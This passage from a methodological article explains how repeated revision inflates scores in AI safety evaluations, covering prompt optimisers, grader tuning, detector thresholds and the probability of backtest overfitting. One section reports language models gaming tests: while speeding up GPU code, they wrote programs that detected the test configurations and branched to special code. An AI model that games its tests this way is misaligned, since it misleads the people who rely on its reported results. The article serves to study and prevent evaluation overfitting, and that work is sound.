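| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA overstated its gains by 19 to 27 points and MIPROv2 by 5 to 7. GEPA had more candidates to choose from, about 91 compared with at most 16, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. If GEPA's 91 prompts are treated as a fixed list, the selection model predicts overstatements of 14.1 and 12.6 points, but the actual ones were 26.5 and 18.8. MIPROv2's overstatements were below the predicted 9.0 and 7.7 points. GEPA built its list through selection on the same items, so these results fit the idea that repeated revision inflates gains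 more than a single choice from an equally long fixed list.

These figures concern the validation scores that the optimisers use to choose prompts. The GEPA paper reports results on separate test sets, so its published gains don't have this fault.

Evaluators usually revise a prompt that already works, so there is less to gain, but luck can inflate the measured gain just as much. When the researchers restarted GEPA from one of its own best prompts with 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, while the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

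A small validation set doesn't always produce a worse prompt. GEPA's true gains were no larger with 256 items than with 16, because the smaller set let it try about ten times as many prompts for the same number of evaluations. MIPROv2's true gain on TREC, however, doubled with the larger set.

Other studies have found that anywhere from almost none to most of the gain on validation data carries over to test data. In one experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), the best prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on validation data and 0.1 points on test data. The 17 revised prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) gained an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data. Revision can also make a prompt much worse. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt.

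### Stricter acceptance rules and a separate audit

One remedy is to accept fewer changes. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. One required a statistically significant improvement. Another, called select-then-confirm, chose a rewrite on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also did better on the other half. The third used a pilot study to estimate how often rewrites help, and based the acceptance threshold on that estimate.

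None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points lower in true gain and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test accepted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC and lost 7 to 12 points of true gain. The pilot-based rule had beaten greedy acceptance on single decisions with fresh items, but that advantage disappeared when the loop reused the same items.

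Select-then-confirm also did not correct the reported score, which was still 10 to 18 points too high. An evaluator who confirms changes on the same items round after round is also selecting on those items.

What did work was to leave the loop alone and measure its result separately. The researchers scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search itself needed with 16 items. It removed an average bias of 10.8 points from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. (SIREN, a method for correcting scores after such a search, also relies on held-out data.)

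The remaining error is about as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. When two versions have similar accuracy but disagree on 20% of items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.2/n), which is 5.6 points for 64 items and 2 points for 500. A 64-item audit can therefore expose a false 25-point improvement but can't confirm a real 3-point one.

### Whether these sizes carry over to safety evaluations

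These are classification and arithmetic tasks with fixed correct answers. For the same amounts of inflation to appear in a safety evaluation, several things would have to be similar:

- the number of independent test items;
- the number of rounds, and of versions per round;
- how often two versions get different verdicts on the same item;
- how much the versions differ in true quality;
- the amount of random error in the replies and the grading.

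Most safety datasets are closer in size to the sets of 64 and 256 items than to the sets of 16, although a dataset with many related prompts is effectively smaller than its item count. Some choices, such as MLCommons's choice of attack settings, are based on very small sets.

Scores near 0% or 100% vary less by chance. On GSM8K, where the newer model already scored 95%, GEPA's final validation score was only 3.6 points too high even with 16 items. An attack that almost never works would likewise show little inflation.

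Safety evaluations also have sources of error that these experiments lacked. Replies vary from one run to the next, and graders make mistakes. Random mistakes add noise and increase the inflation. When a grader makes the same mistake consistently, repeated revision can produce an attack that exploits it. That attack will also score well on new requests if the grader is the same, so testing on a holdout won't reveal the problem unless people label some of the replies.

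### Programs written to fit the test

Gallego studied a loop that revises computer programs instead of prompts. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up programs for graphics chips on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received detailed results from a few test configurations, such as particular problem sizes, and wrote a new version. The loop kept the new version if it scored higher. Gallego then ran the highest-scoring version on one new configuration.

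Of 53 programs that gained at least 5% on the test configurations, 16 did not gain that much on the new one. Two of these were real improvements, but the chip was already running near its limit. The other 14 depended in some way on the configurations used in the search. The table gives five examples, with speeds relative to the starting program.

| What made the program fit the test | Tested configurations | New configuration |
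|---|---|---|
| A fast path only for the polynomial degree used in the tests | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| A fast path only for a tested problem size | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| A shared routine tuned to the tested mode | 2.10× | 0.34× |
| A path the tests never ran, containing a wrong constant | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| A method suited to evenly spread data | 6.87× | 1.02× |

Most of these programs detected the test by checking the problem size and other settings that the testing software passed to them, then switched to special code when the settings matched a test configuration. Nobody had asked the models to cheat. One task description banned hard-coding such values, so the winning program read the value at run time and branched on it.

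A prompt can contain the same kind of special case in ordinary language. A grader's instructions may gain a rule that fits two odd replies in the development set, and a refusal prompt may end up listing the exact topics of the test requests. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* raises the possibility that an automatic optimiser could copy test items into the prompt. Searching the final prompt for distinctive phrases from the test items will catch copying, but it won't catch every special case. The third program in the table contained no check of the configuration.

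Gallego also found a clear case of holdout leakage. Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the new configuration. Some models wrote special code for it, and their programs easily passed the final test. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, the special code that depended on them disappeared. On one task, the result on the new configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the starting speed.

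Keeping the holdout secret isn't enough if people or models can predict what is in it. One program had a special code path for a standard cryptographic setting that a model could have learned from public sources. Holding out one of a benchmark's well-known harm categories may create a similar problem, because a developer can write a rule for every category on the public list.

The 30% failure rate comes from one type of chip and one search per model and task, so it may not hold elsewhere. But the study shows that a simple loop that keeps a change if it scores better can produce programs that fit the test, even if nobody intends it.

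### Graders tuned on human labels

Evaluators usually tune a grader by revising its instructions until its verdicts match human labels. If they then report its agreement with those same labels, as MLCommons did, the figure will probably be too high.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) revised the instructions for a grader that judges whether a text accurately reports the facts it was given. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and 540 human labels for the revisions, and held out another 108 labels. They then tested several models with the final instructions on both sets, measuring agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

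DeepSeek's agreement fell from 0.555 on the tuning labels to 0.350 on the others. Kimi K3, which the researchers hadn't used for tuning, stayed at 0.71. They took DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting, and the other models' stable results support that interpretation. But there were only 108 labels, and DeepSeek's exact agreement fell just from 54.8% to 48.1%, about 1.3 standard errors, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

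One study tested whether models report false facts less accurately than true ones, and the choice of grader affected its main result. On the same texts, the accuracy penalty for false facts was more than three times as large when DeepSeek was the grader as when Kimi was. Yet on the tuning labels, 81% of DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human score on a five-point scale. A grader can therefore agree fairly well with people overall and still distort the comparison between false and true facts.

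Safety evaluations usually compare attacks or systems, so evaluators need to check the grader on each one. Beyer and colleagues ran two common graders on 5.3 million replies, and for some attacks the success rates from the two graders differed by up to 25%. They suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence. If the grader is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample of 100 replies estimates that error rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

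The human labels must also stay independent of the grader. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), people labelled 138 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, then re-examined every label that disagreed with the grader. The grader agreed with 94% of the resulting labels. When a grader gives only two verdicts, this kind of review can raise agreement but never lower it, because nobody rechecks cases where the person and the grader made the same mistake. It would be better to have someone review a random sample of all the labels without knowing which verdicts came from the grader, or to also report the agreement from before the review.

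Small label sets make it hard to choose between graders. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared versions of a system that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Two sets of prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples, but their accuracy on 120 held-out examples differed by 8.3 points.

### Thresholds chosen on the data they are scored on

A detector of harmful prompts usually gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold. Choosing a threshold is also a choice among candidate detectors, though this is easy to forget because changing it takes no retraining.

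In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report how much revising against a fixed test set can affect a score. They measured their detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. On 50 prompts, its F1 was 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. They had also compared at least eight versions of the detector on those 50 prompts. On 200 new prompts, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.714.

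Even the F1 of 0.714 is slightly too high, because the researchers found it by trying thresholds on those same 200 prompts. It is also only a little better than the 0.667 that flagging every prompt would give, since half of the prompts were harmful. At the threshold that produced 0.714, the detector flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Some of the drop from 0.92 must come from differences between the datasets, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of threshold tuning alone. The researchers themselves warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set.

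Medical researchers have isolated the effect of choosing a cutoff on the same data used to test it. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, combined data on 44,503 people and repeatedly drew small samples from them. In each sample, they picked the cutoff that best separated people with and without major depression. The share of cases the questionnaire seemed to catch was too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000.

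Only about 10% of participants had depression, so a study of 100 people had around ten cases. Likewise, a detector's measured catch rate is only as reliable as the number of harmful prompts in the test set allows, whatever the set's total size.

The false-alarm rate has a similar problem. Suppose a developer allows 1% false alarms and, using 100 harmless prompts, lowers the threshold as far as possible while only one scores above it. The measured rate is 1%, but the expected rate on new harmless prompts is 2 in 101, or about 2%. With 1,000 harmless prompts and ten allowed false alarms, the expected rate would be 11 in 1,001, or about 1.1%.

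Goehausen and Sousa mostly avoided this by choosing thresholds on a small part of the training data. But when comparing their detector with competitors, they matched each competitor's false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold on the same prompts they were scoring. They call this "double-dipping" and acknowledge that it slightly favours their detector.

### Separate data for writing, choosing and reporting

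To revise freely and still report an honest score, an evaluator needs three sets of data, with each prompt family entirely in one of them:

1. **Writing.** Read the replies, study the failures and revise as often as necessary. Don't report any scores from this set.
2. **Choosing.** Run a short list of finished versions and compare their scores, without reading the replies. Pick the winner and set its threshold here.
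3. **Reporting.** Freeze the prompt, grader, threshold and number of tries, then run the starting version and the final one once. Report both scores, the difference between them and its margin of error.

It's best to finish the grader before revising attacks or defences. If the grader changes later, old and new scores in the trial ledger aren't comparable until someone regrades the stored replies. The grader needs its own three sets of labelled replies, and the reporting set should include replies from every attack and system in the final comparison.

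With 300 unrelated requests, an evaluator might use 50 to write prompts, 100 to choose between them and 150 to report the final score. At a true success rate of 30%, that score would have a standard error of 3.7 points. GEPA's results suggest that choosing with a small set needn't lead to a worse prompt. When requests are scarce, it therefore usually makes sense to keep more of them for reporting.

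If the evaluator goes back to revising because the final result is disappointing, the data held out for that result has influenced the revision, so the next version needs new data for its final score.

### Signs that the procedure has failed

Rerunning the winning version on the same set used to choose it can reveal whether lucky replies raised its score, just as it can for attacks. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an AI agent reran its best prompt this way and the score fell by 4.2 points.

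Another warning sign is a score that keeps rising on the set used to choose revisions while the gain on separate audit items stays flat. Rankings can also differ between validation and test. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI agents repeatedly revised a system. On a set of command-line tasks, the agent with the best validation score got 13.5% on the test, while another agent got 22.4%.

Repeating the threshold choice on different parts of the data also helps. Goehausen and Sousa's five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but the detector's F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. If F1 had varied too, the evaluator would need more data before settling on a threshold.

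Even if none of these signs appears, the evaluator should still check what the people and models making the revisions could know about the reporting set. Some of Gallego's programs did just as well on the new configuration as on the old ones because the task description given to the models had specified the new configuration.

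## Estimating the probability that a chosen candidate is overfit

An evaluator who has scored several candidates on the same requests can check, without running anything new, how reliable the choice among them was. The evaluator repeats the choice using half of the requests and looks at how the winner does on the other half. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues developed this check for trading strategies in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014).

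The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the candidate with the best in-sample score ranks below the median out-of-sample. In practice, a candidate that ranks exactly at the median also counts as overfit. Picking a candidate at random would give a PBO of about 0.5, so a value near 0 means that the in-sample scores were a useful guide, and a value well above 0.5 suggests that they were misleading. PBO applies only to the choice between finished candidates, not to how they were built.

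### How the procedure works

Bailey and colleagues estimate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) with combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. The method needs a table with a row for each request, a column for each candidate, and a result in every cell.

1. Divide the requests into an even number of equal blocks, S.
2. List every way to choose half of the blocks. There are 6 ways with four blocks, 70 with eight and 12,870 with 16.
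3. For each of these splits, treat the chosen blocks as in-sample and the others as out-of-sample. Find the candidate with the best in-sample score.
4. Rank all N candidates by their out-of-sample scores, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Divide the winner's rank by N + 1 to get its relative rank, ω.
5. Calculate the logit, λ = ln[ω / (1 − ω)]. It is positive if the winner is above the median, zero if it is at the median and negative if it is below.
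6. Divide the number of splits with a logit of zero or less by the total number of splits. The result is the PBO.

Dividing by N + 1 instead of N keeps ω below 1, so the logit always exists. PBO can be computed without the logits, as the fraction of splits where ω is at most 0.5. But the logits also show how far the winner falls, which matters because a winner that usually slips to just below the median is less worrying than one that usually comes last.

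Combinatorial purged cross-validation, described earlier, also recombines blocks, but it usually tests on less data than it uses to choose a candidate. Here both parts are the same size, so the two scores are equally noisy, and each half is used once for choosing and once for testing.

Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most purposes. They also want many more than ten candidates, because with N candidates the relative rank can take only N values.

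### Four attacks and six splits

Suppose an evaluator runs four attacks on 100 requests, divided into four blocks of 25. The table gives the number of successes.

| Attack | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 31 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 29 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 28 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 27 |

Attack A has the highest total, so the evaluator would pick it and report a success rate of 31%.

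In the split that uses blocks 1 and 2 for choosing, A wins with 12 + 5 = 17 successes, against 16 for B, 13 for C and 14 for D. In blocks 3 and 4, A has 14 successes, behind C with 15 but ahead of B and D with 13 each. Counting up from the worst, A ranks 3 out of 4, so its relative rank is 3/5 and its logit is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The other five splits work the same way.

| In-sample blocks | In-sample successes (A, B, C, D) | Winner | Out-of-sample successes (A, B, C, D) | Winner's rank | ω | λ |
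|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 17, 16, 13, 14 | A | 14, 13, 15, 13 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 3 | 18, 15, 17, 12 | A | 13, 14, 11, 15 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 1 and 4 | 20, 12, 10, 17 | A | 11, 17, 18, 10 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 2 and 3 | 11, 17, 18, 10 | C | 20, 12, 10, 17 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 2 and 4 | 13, 14, 11, 15 | D | 18, 15, 17, 12 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 3 and 4 | 14, 13, 15, 13 | C | 17, 16, 13, 14 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |

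Five of the six logits are negative, so the PBO is 5/6, or 0.83. The winner's average success rate falls from 34.3% in-sample to 24.3% out-of-sample.

Bailey and colleagues use "performance degradation" to mean the relationship between the winner's in-sample and out-of-sample scores across the splits. They fit a straight line through the pairs of scores, and a negative slope means that winners with higher in-sample scores tend to do worse out-of-sample. The slope here is −0.33, so a winner that scores one point higher in-sample scores about a third of a point lower out-of-sample, on average.

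They also calculate how often the winner loses money out of sample. An attack's success rate can't be negative, so an evaluator could instead count the splits in which the winning attack does no better than the plain requests. They also compare the winners' out-of-sample scores with those of a candidate picked at random. In the example, a random attack succeeds 28.75% of the time on average, more often than the winners, which succeed 24.3% of the time.

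These results can't be taken literally, because they imply that the evaluator would do better to choose an attack at random. At worst, the scores contain no information about which attack is best, and choosing by score would then do as well as choosing at random.

### Why the winner does so badly in the other half

Attack A has 31 successes in the whole table. It wins three of the splits with 17, 18 and 20 successes in one half, which leaves 14, 13 and 11 in the other. Each extra success in one half is one fewer in the other, so the slope for any single attack is exactly −1, however good it is. The overall slope is less steep only because different attacks win different splits.

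The attack that wins one half has usually had some luck there, and because its total in the table is fixed, a higher score in one half means a lower score in the other. Luck on these requests would not lower its score on new ones. If all four attacks had the same total, the in-sample winner would come last out-of-sample in every split without ties, and the PBO would be 1. The example is close to this case, with totals from 27 to 31. If the four attacks were equally good and their errors independent, chance alone would typically spread the totals more widely, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

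The 10-point fall overstates the inflation for the same reason. If all four attacks have a true success rate of 28.75%, the winner's 34.3% is 5.6 points too high, and the evaluator should expect its rate to fall by that much on new requests. The other 4.4 points come from testing the winner on the half where it did worse by chance.

Bailey and colleagues deliberately created the extreme case in one test. They simulated 100 worthless strategies over 1,000 days and adjusted each so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly zero. The PBO came out close to 1, which they took as correct. But on new prices, the winner would rank in the lower half only about half the time, because all 100 strategies are equally worthless.

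*A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* (2021) makes this criticism and demonstrates it with 200 rules for trading the S&P 500. When the researcher replaced each rule's average return with a small random number, the best rule in one half of the data tended to be the worst in the other. The paper attributes this to the design of the method, not to the rules.

Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation can also be too optimistic. When the researcher raised one rule's return by 19 percentage points a year, putting it far above the rest, the method gave the most optimistic results of those compared. A large lead in the full table carries over to both halves, whether it came from skill or luck.

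### Candidates that are equally good

These errors cancel out on average when all candidates have the same true rate. For any split fixed in advance, the two halves contain unrelated requests, so the in-sample winner is equally likely to have any out-of-sample rank. The candidates' PBO therefore averages about 0.5 over many sets of requests.

But an evaluator has only one set of requests, and the PBO varies widely from set to set. We can calculate how much it varies when there are two candidates and many blocks. Suppose attack A has D more successes than attack B over all the requests. In a random half, A's lead is D/2 plus some chance amount, and in the other half it is D/2 minus the same amount. The halves have different winners when the chance amount is larger than D/2 in either direction.

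The share of splits in which this happens is approximately the p-value for the difference between A and B, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if the attacks were equally good. When they are equally good, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the PBO is below 0.2 for one set of requests in five and above 0.8 for another one in five. An evaluator who gets a PBO of 0.83 therefore has little reason to think the true situation is worse than a tie.

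When several attacks are equally good, the evaluator loses nothing by picking any one of them, but would be wrong to claim that it is the strongest. Likewise, a high PBO is no reason to discard a set of strategies that are all skilful but similar, since Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that PBO will be high in that case.

"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" suggests that it would be customary to reject a choice with a PBO above 0.05. That threshold seems too strict for choosing an attack, since several attacks may be about equally good and the evaluator has to use one of them. It makes more sense for publishing a ranking.

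### How accurate the estimate is

Bailey and colleagues also tested tables in which 99 strategies were worthless and one was good. They give a range for the PBO in each case:

| Sharpe ratio of the good strategy | 100 strategies, 1,000 days | 200 strategies, 1,000 days | 100 strategies, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

PBO falls when the good strategy is better or there are more days of data, and rises when there are more worthless strategies to choose from. An evaluator would want a measure of overfitting to change in these directions.

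The researchers also checked the size of the PBO estimates by comparing the average PBO from 1,000 simulated tables with a separate calculation of how often the winner truly fell below the median. The average error was 2.1 percentage points, the largest was 9.9, and nearly all the errors overstated overfitting.

This check could not have revealed the problem with fixed totals. In the simulations used for comparison, the researchers again adjusted every strategy to have an exact Sharpe ratio over the whole period, so a strategy that was lucky in the first half had to be unlucky in the second. The two methods agree partly because they share this constraint. The comparison also uses averages over many tables, so it gives little information about how far a single estimate may be from the truth.

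Different methods gave quite different estimates of the PBO for the 200 trading rules with unaltered returns. Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation gave 0.32, a method that resampled the price history gave 0.44, and two Bayesian models gave 0.17 and about 0.40. The Bayesian models first estimate how good each rule might really be, then simulate both the past data used for choosing and the future data used for testing. Since the simulated future is new data, a rule that was lucky in the simulated past doesn't have to be unlucky in the future. But the estimate depends on the model's assumptions, as the difference between 0.17 and 0.40 shows.

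### Criticism of the overlapping splits

With 16 blocks, two randomly chosen in-sample halves share four of their eight blocks on average. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, object that this overlap makes the out-of-sample results highly correlated, which affects standard errors and statistical tests. In ordinary cross-validation, by contrast, the test parts don't overlap.

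The objection applies to the original paper, in which Bailey and colleagues treat the 12,870 logits from 16 blocks as if they were independent observations and conclude that the standard error of the PBO is below 0.0045. The same reasoning would give six independent observations in the four-attack example. But there are only three ways to divide four blocks into two pairs, each used in both directions, and all six splits use the same 100 requests.

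Overlap makes the PBO estimate look much more precise than it is, but doesn't by itself raise or lower it. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) explains that repeating cross-validation on a fixed dataset measures how much the result depends on the splitting, but not how much it would change with a new sample of data. An evaluator who goes from 8 blocks to 16 gets a smoother estimate, but it still comes from the same requests.

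Bailey and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print. A defender of the method could fairly say that the PBO still describes the table correctly and needs no standard error for that purpose, but most evaluators want to know about requests outside the table. Resampling families with replacement, the usual way to find out, is awkward here because copies of one family could end up in both halves. If there are enough requests, it is simpler to calculate the PBO on two or three separate sets and see whether the values agree.

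Koshiyama and Firoozye also dispute the claim that the method preserves chronological order, because it joins nonadjacent blocks and sometimes tests candidates on data that predates the data used to choose them. Chronological order matters for prices but not for most sets of prompts.

### What happened to backtests later

Finance researchers can compare a backtest with the returns that followed, as Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez did for 215 commercially promoted strategies. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) reports their main result, a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio between the backtest and live trading.

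According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the researchers chose the 215 strategies from a database of about 3,000, and the average strategy had 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports an even larger fall, 90%, for strategies that banks have withdrawn, and adds that investors typically allow for a fall of 50%.

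Funds that follow published rules show a similar pattern. InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don’t live up to the backtesting* describes a study in which such strategies beat the market by an average of 2.77% a year before they became exchange-traded funds. Afterwards they trailed it by 0.44% a year, but that figure is net of fees, which explain part of the change.

Overfitting is only one possible cause of these falls. Other traders may copy a profitable strategy until the profit disappears, or market conditions may change. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) presents evidence that points more specifically to the search. It covers 888 strategies that users developed on Quantopian, an online platform for writing and testing trading algorithms. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, and the more backtests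 a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. Users who run many backtests may differ in other ways, but copying by competitors would not obviously produce this pattern.

These studies show that selected backtests often greatly overstate performance, but they don't test whether PBO would have identified the worst ones. Direct evidence that it would is thin. In a simulation by Bailey and colleagues, a search through 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule found one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 on random prices. After they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version had a ratio of 1.54. The two ratios were similar, but the PBO was 55% for the random prices and 13% for those with the pattern.

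In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) calculated PBO before looking at later returns. Language models proposed trading strategies in these experiments, and the software recorded every strategy it tested. The table gives the best strategy from three of the searches.

| Search | PBO | Sharpe ratio when chosen | Sharpe ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, US shares | 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.18 |
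| Claude Sonnet 5, US shares | 0.51 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, funds holding various assets | 0.80 | 0.37 | −0.23 |

Gencay counts the third search as a success for PBO, because its high PBO indicated that the winner would probably do badly. But the winner's return fell most in the search with the lowest PBO. That winner kept its rank among mostly losing strategies while its return collapsed. Gencay therefore recommends also checking the return on later data. Three searches are too few to show whether PBO predicts failure, especially since all three winners did badly.

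In the S&P 500 study, the best rule had earned over 21% a year, and combinatorially symmetric cross-validation put the probability of backtest overfitting for that choice at a moderate 0.32. Over the next 1,000 trading days, the rule returned an average of about −5% a year.

### Using PBO in a safety evaluation

No published study appears to have applied PBO to an AI benchmark or safety evaluation. Gencay argues that the same problem arises whenever an AI agent searches for solutions and reports its best result, but has tested the approach only in trading.

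Safety evaluations suit the method in some ways. A success rate makes sense on any subset of requests, whereas a Sharpe ratio needs a long enough run of returns. A complete trial ledger already contains the table the method needs.

An evaluator should keep each prompt family whole within a block. In the earlier example, 20 equally good attacks are tested on 40 families of five prompts, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.5. If the evaluator assigns prompts to blocks at random, most families will have members on both sides of every split, and the PBO will average about 0.15. If each family stays in one block, the PBO will average 0.5, the correct value for equally good attacks. The number of families therefore limits the number of blocks. Forty families could make ten blocks of four, which gives 252 splits.

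Every candidate also needs a score on every request. If one attack skipped the hardest block because of a server error, its rank would depend on which half contains that block. Automatic optimisers leave similar gaps when they drop weak prompts after a few requests. The evaluator can run the missing combinations, or use only the requests that all candidates have attempted if nobody chose those requests because of their results.

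Candidates tie more often when they are scored by counts of successes than by returns. The *pbo* function in fynance, a software library for financial research, gives tied candidates the average of their ranks. The evaluator also needs a rule for breaking ties in the half of the data used for choosing, such as preferring the cheaper attack, and should set it in advance.

### Which candidates to include

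PBO depends on the list of candidates as well as their scores. Suppose the evaluator in the four-attack example adds four attacks that never succeed. Each in-sample half still has the same winner, but that winner now always beats at least four of the eight candidates in the other half. PBO drops from 0.83 to zero, even though the winner's success rate still falls by 10 points.

Bailey and colleagues warn against padding the list with candidates that are bound to fail. They also warn against hiding trials, which they compare to removing patients from a drug trial after finding that the drug didn't help them. The list should contain every candidate the evaluator seriously considered. Evaluators can check for padding by recalculating the PBO without the weakest candidates. If it rises sharply, the original low value only showed that the winner was better than some very poor alternatives.

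For the same reason, evaluators shouldn't optimize for PBO. Adjusting the list or the blocks until the PBO looks good is one more choice made on the same data. Bailey and colleagues call it a "gross misuse" to guide the search with the method.

PBO also estimates the risk of overfitting for a choice made on half of the data. In the four-attack example, each split chooses an attack on 50 requests, but the evaluator chooses on all 100. If one attack is truly better than the others, the actual choice is more reliable than the PBO suggests. Bailey and colleagues advise having twice as many observations as the real choice will use, but few evaluators have enough requests to do this.

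### Faults that affect both halves

A low PBO means little if both halves of the data have the same fault. Gencay demonstrated this with a strategy that was useless for real trading because it used the next day's prices. Those prices inflated its results in every period, giving it a Sharpe ratio of about 35 on the data used for choosing and over 50 on later data. It passed both the PBO test and the deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of strategies tried.

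In a safety evaluation, PBO can't detect contamination or consistent grader errors, and it can't show how the chosen candidate would do on requests from a new source. Bailey and colleagues note a similar limit in finance, where a strategy may fit market conditions that happened to last throughout the data.

Revising prompts causes a more common fault. Suppose someone reads the replies to all 100 requests and writes a new attack prompt that suits them. That prompt will probably do well in every block because its author has already seen them all. Splitting the requests afterwards doesn't undo this, so the PBO will be too low. Each of the automatic prompt searches in the previous section would have the same problem if it had used the whole table to decide which revisions to keep.

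Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each guided search, so that early, weak versions don't make the winner look good by comparison. This doesn't remove the leak, because the final version of each search still fits all the requests.

If the search is automatic, an evaluator can solve the problem by rerunning all of it on each in-sample half and scoring the resulting candidates on the other half. This takes six searches with four blocks. With 16 blocks it would take 12,870, so the evaluator would have to use a random sample of the splits. A person can't rerun manual revisions this way and needs new requests.

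Even without these faults, PBO gives only the winner's likely rank. *A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* cautions that the method can't estimate the future performance of a particular chosen strategy. In the four-attack example, the six out-of-sample scores belong to three different attacks, so their average of 24.3% doesn't estimate attack A's success rate on new requests.

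## Correcting the best score for the number of candidates tried

PBO measures whether a winner tends to keep its rank, but readers of a safety evaluation usually want to know whether they can believe the winner's score. An evaluator who has recorded how many candidates competed can calculate how high the best score would be by luck alone and compare the winner's score with that. In finance, the standard tool for this is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014.

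### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A researcher who has tested N strategies starts with the variance of their Sharpe ratios, V. If all N strategies were worthless, the best would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The part in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For 20 candidates it gives 1.90, close to the exact 1.87. As Chalana (2017) explains in *Predicting and Preventing Overfitting of Financial Models*, the approximation works because the maximum of N normal draws follows the Gumbel distribution more closely as N grows.

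The researcher then compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with this threshold:

DSR = Φ{(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √[1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4]}.

T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period, such as per day. The skewness, γ₃, is negative when a strategy has occasional large losses. The kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for normal returns and higher when extreme returns are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make the Sharpe ratio harder to estimate, so they lower the result for a strategy that beats the threshold.

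For example, a researcher tests 100 strategies on five years of daily prices, and the strategies' yearly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck alone would put the best ratio at about 2.53 × 0.5, or 1.27. If the best strategy has a ratio of 2.0 and normally distributed returns, the researcher can be over 99.99% confident that its true ratio is above zero, but only 95% confident that it is above 1.27. If the returns have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20, the 95% drops to 92%. The number of strategies matters much more here than the shape of the return distribution.

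Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a confidence level and not a corrected Sharpe ratio, so it doesn't estimate how much the strategy will earn.

### The same calculation for success rates

The calculation is simpler for attacks because each attempt either succeeds or fails. The success rate alone determines the variance, so the calculation needs no separate terms for skewness and kurtosis. With 20 candidates, each tested on 50 requests, and a mean success rate of 30%, the best would score about 42% by luck alone.

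If the winner scores 46% (23 successes out of 50), it is 16 points above the average attack's 30%, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99%. But it is only 4 points above 42%, which corresponds to a confidence of about 71%.

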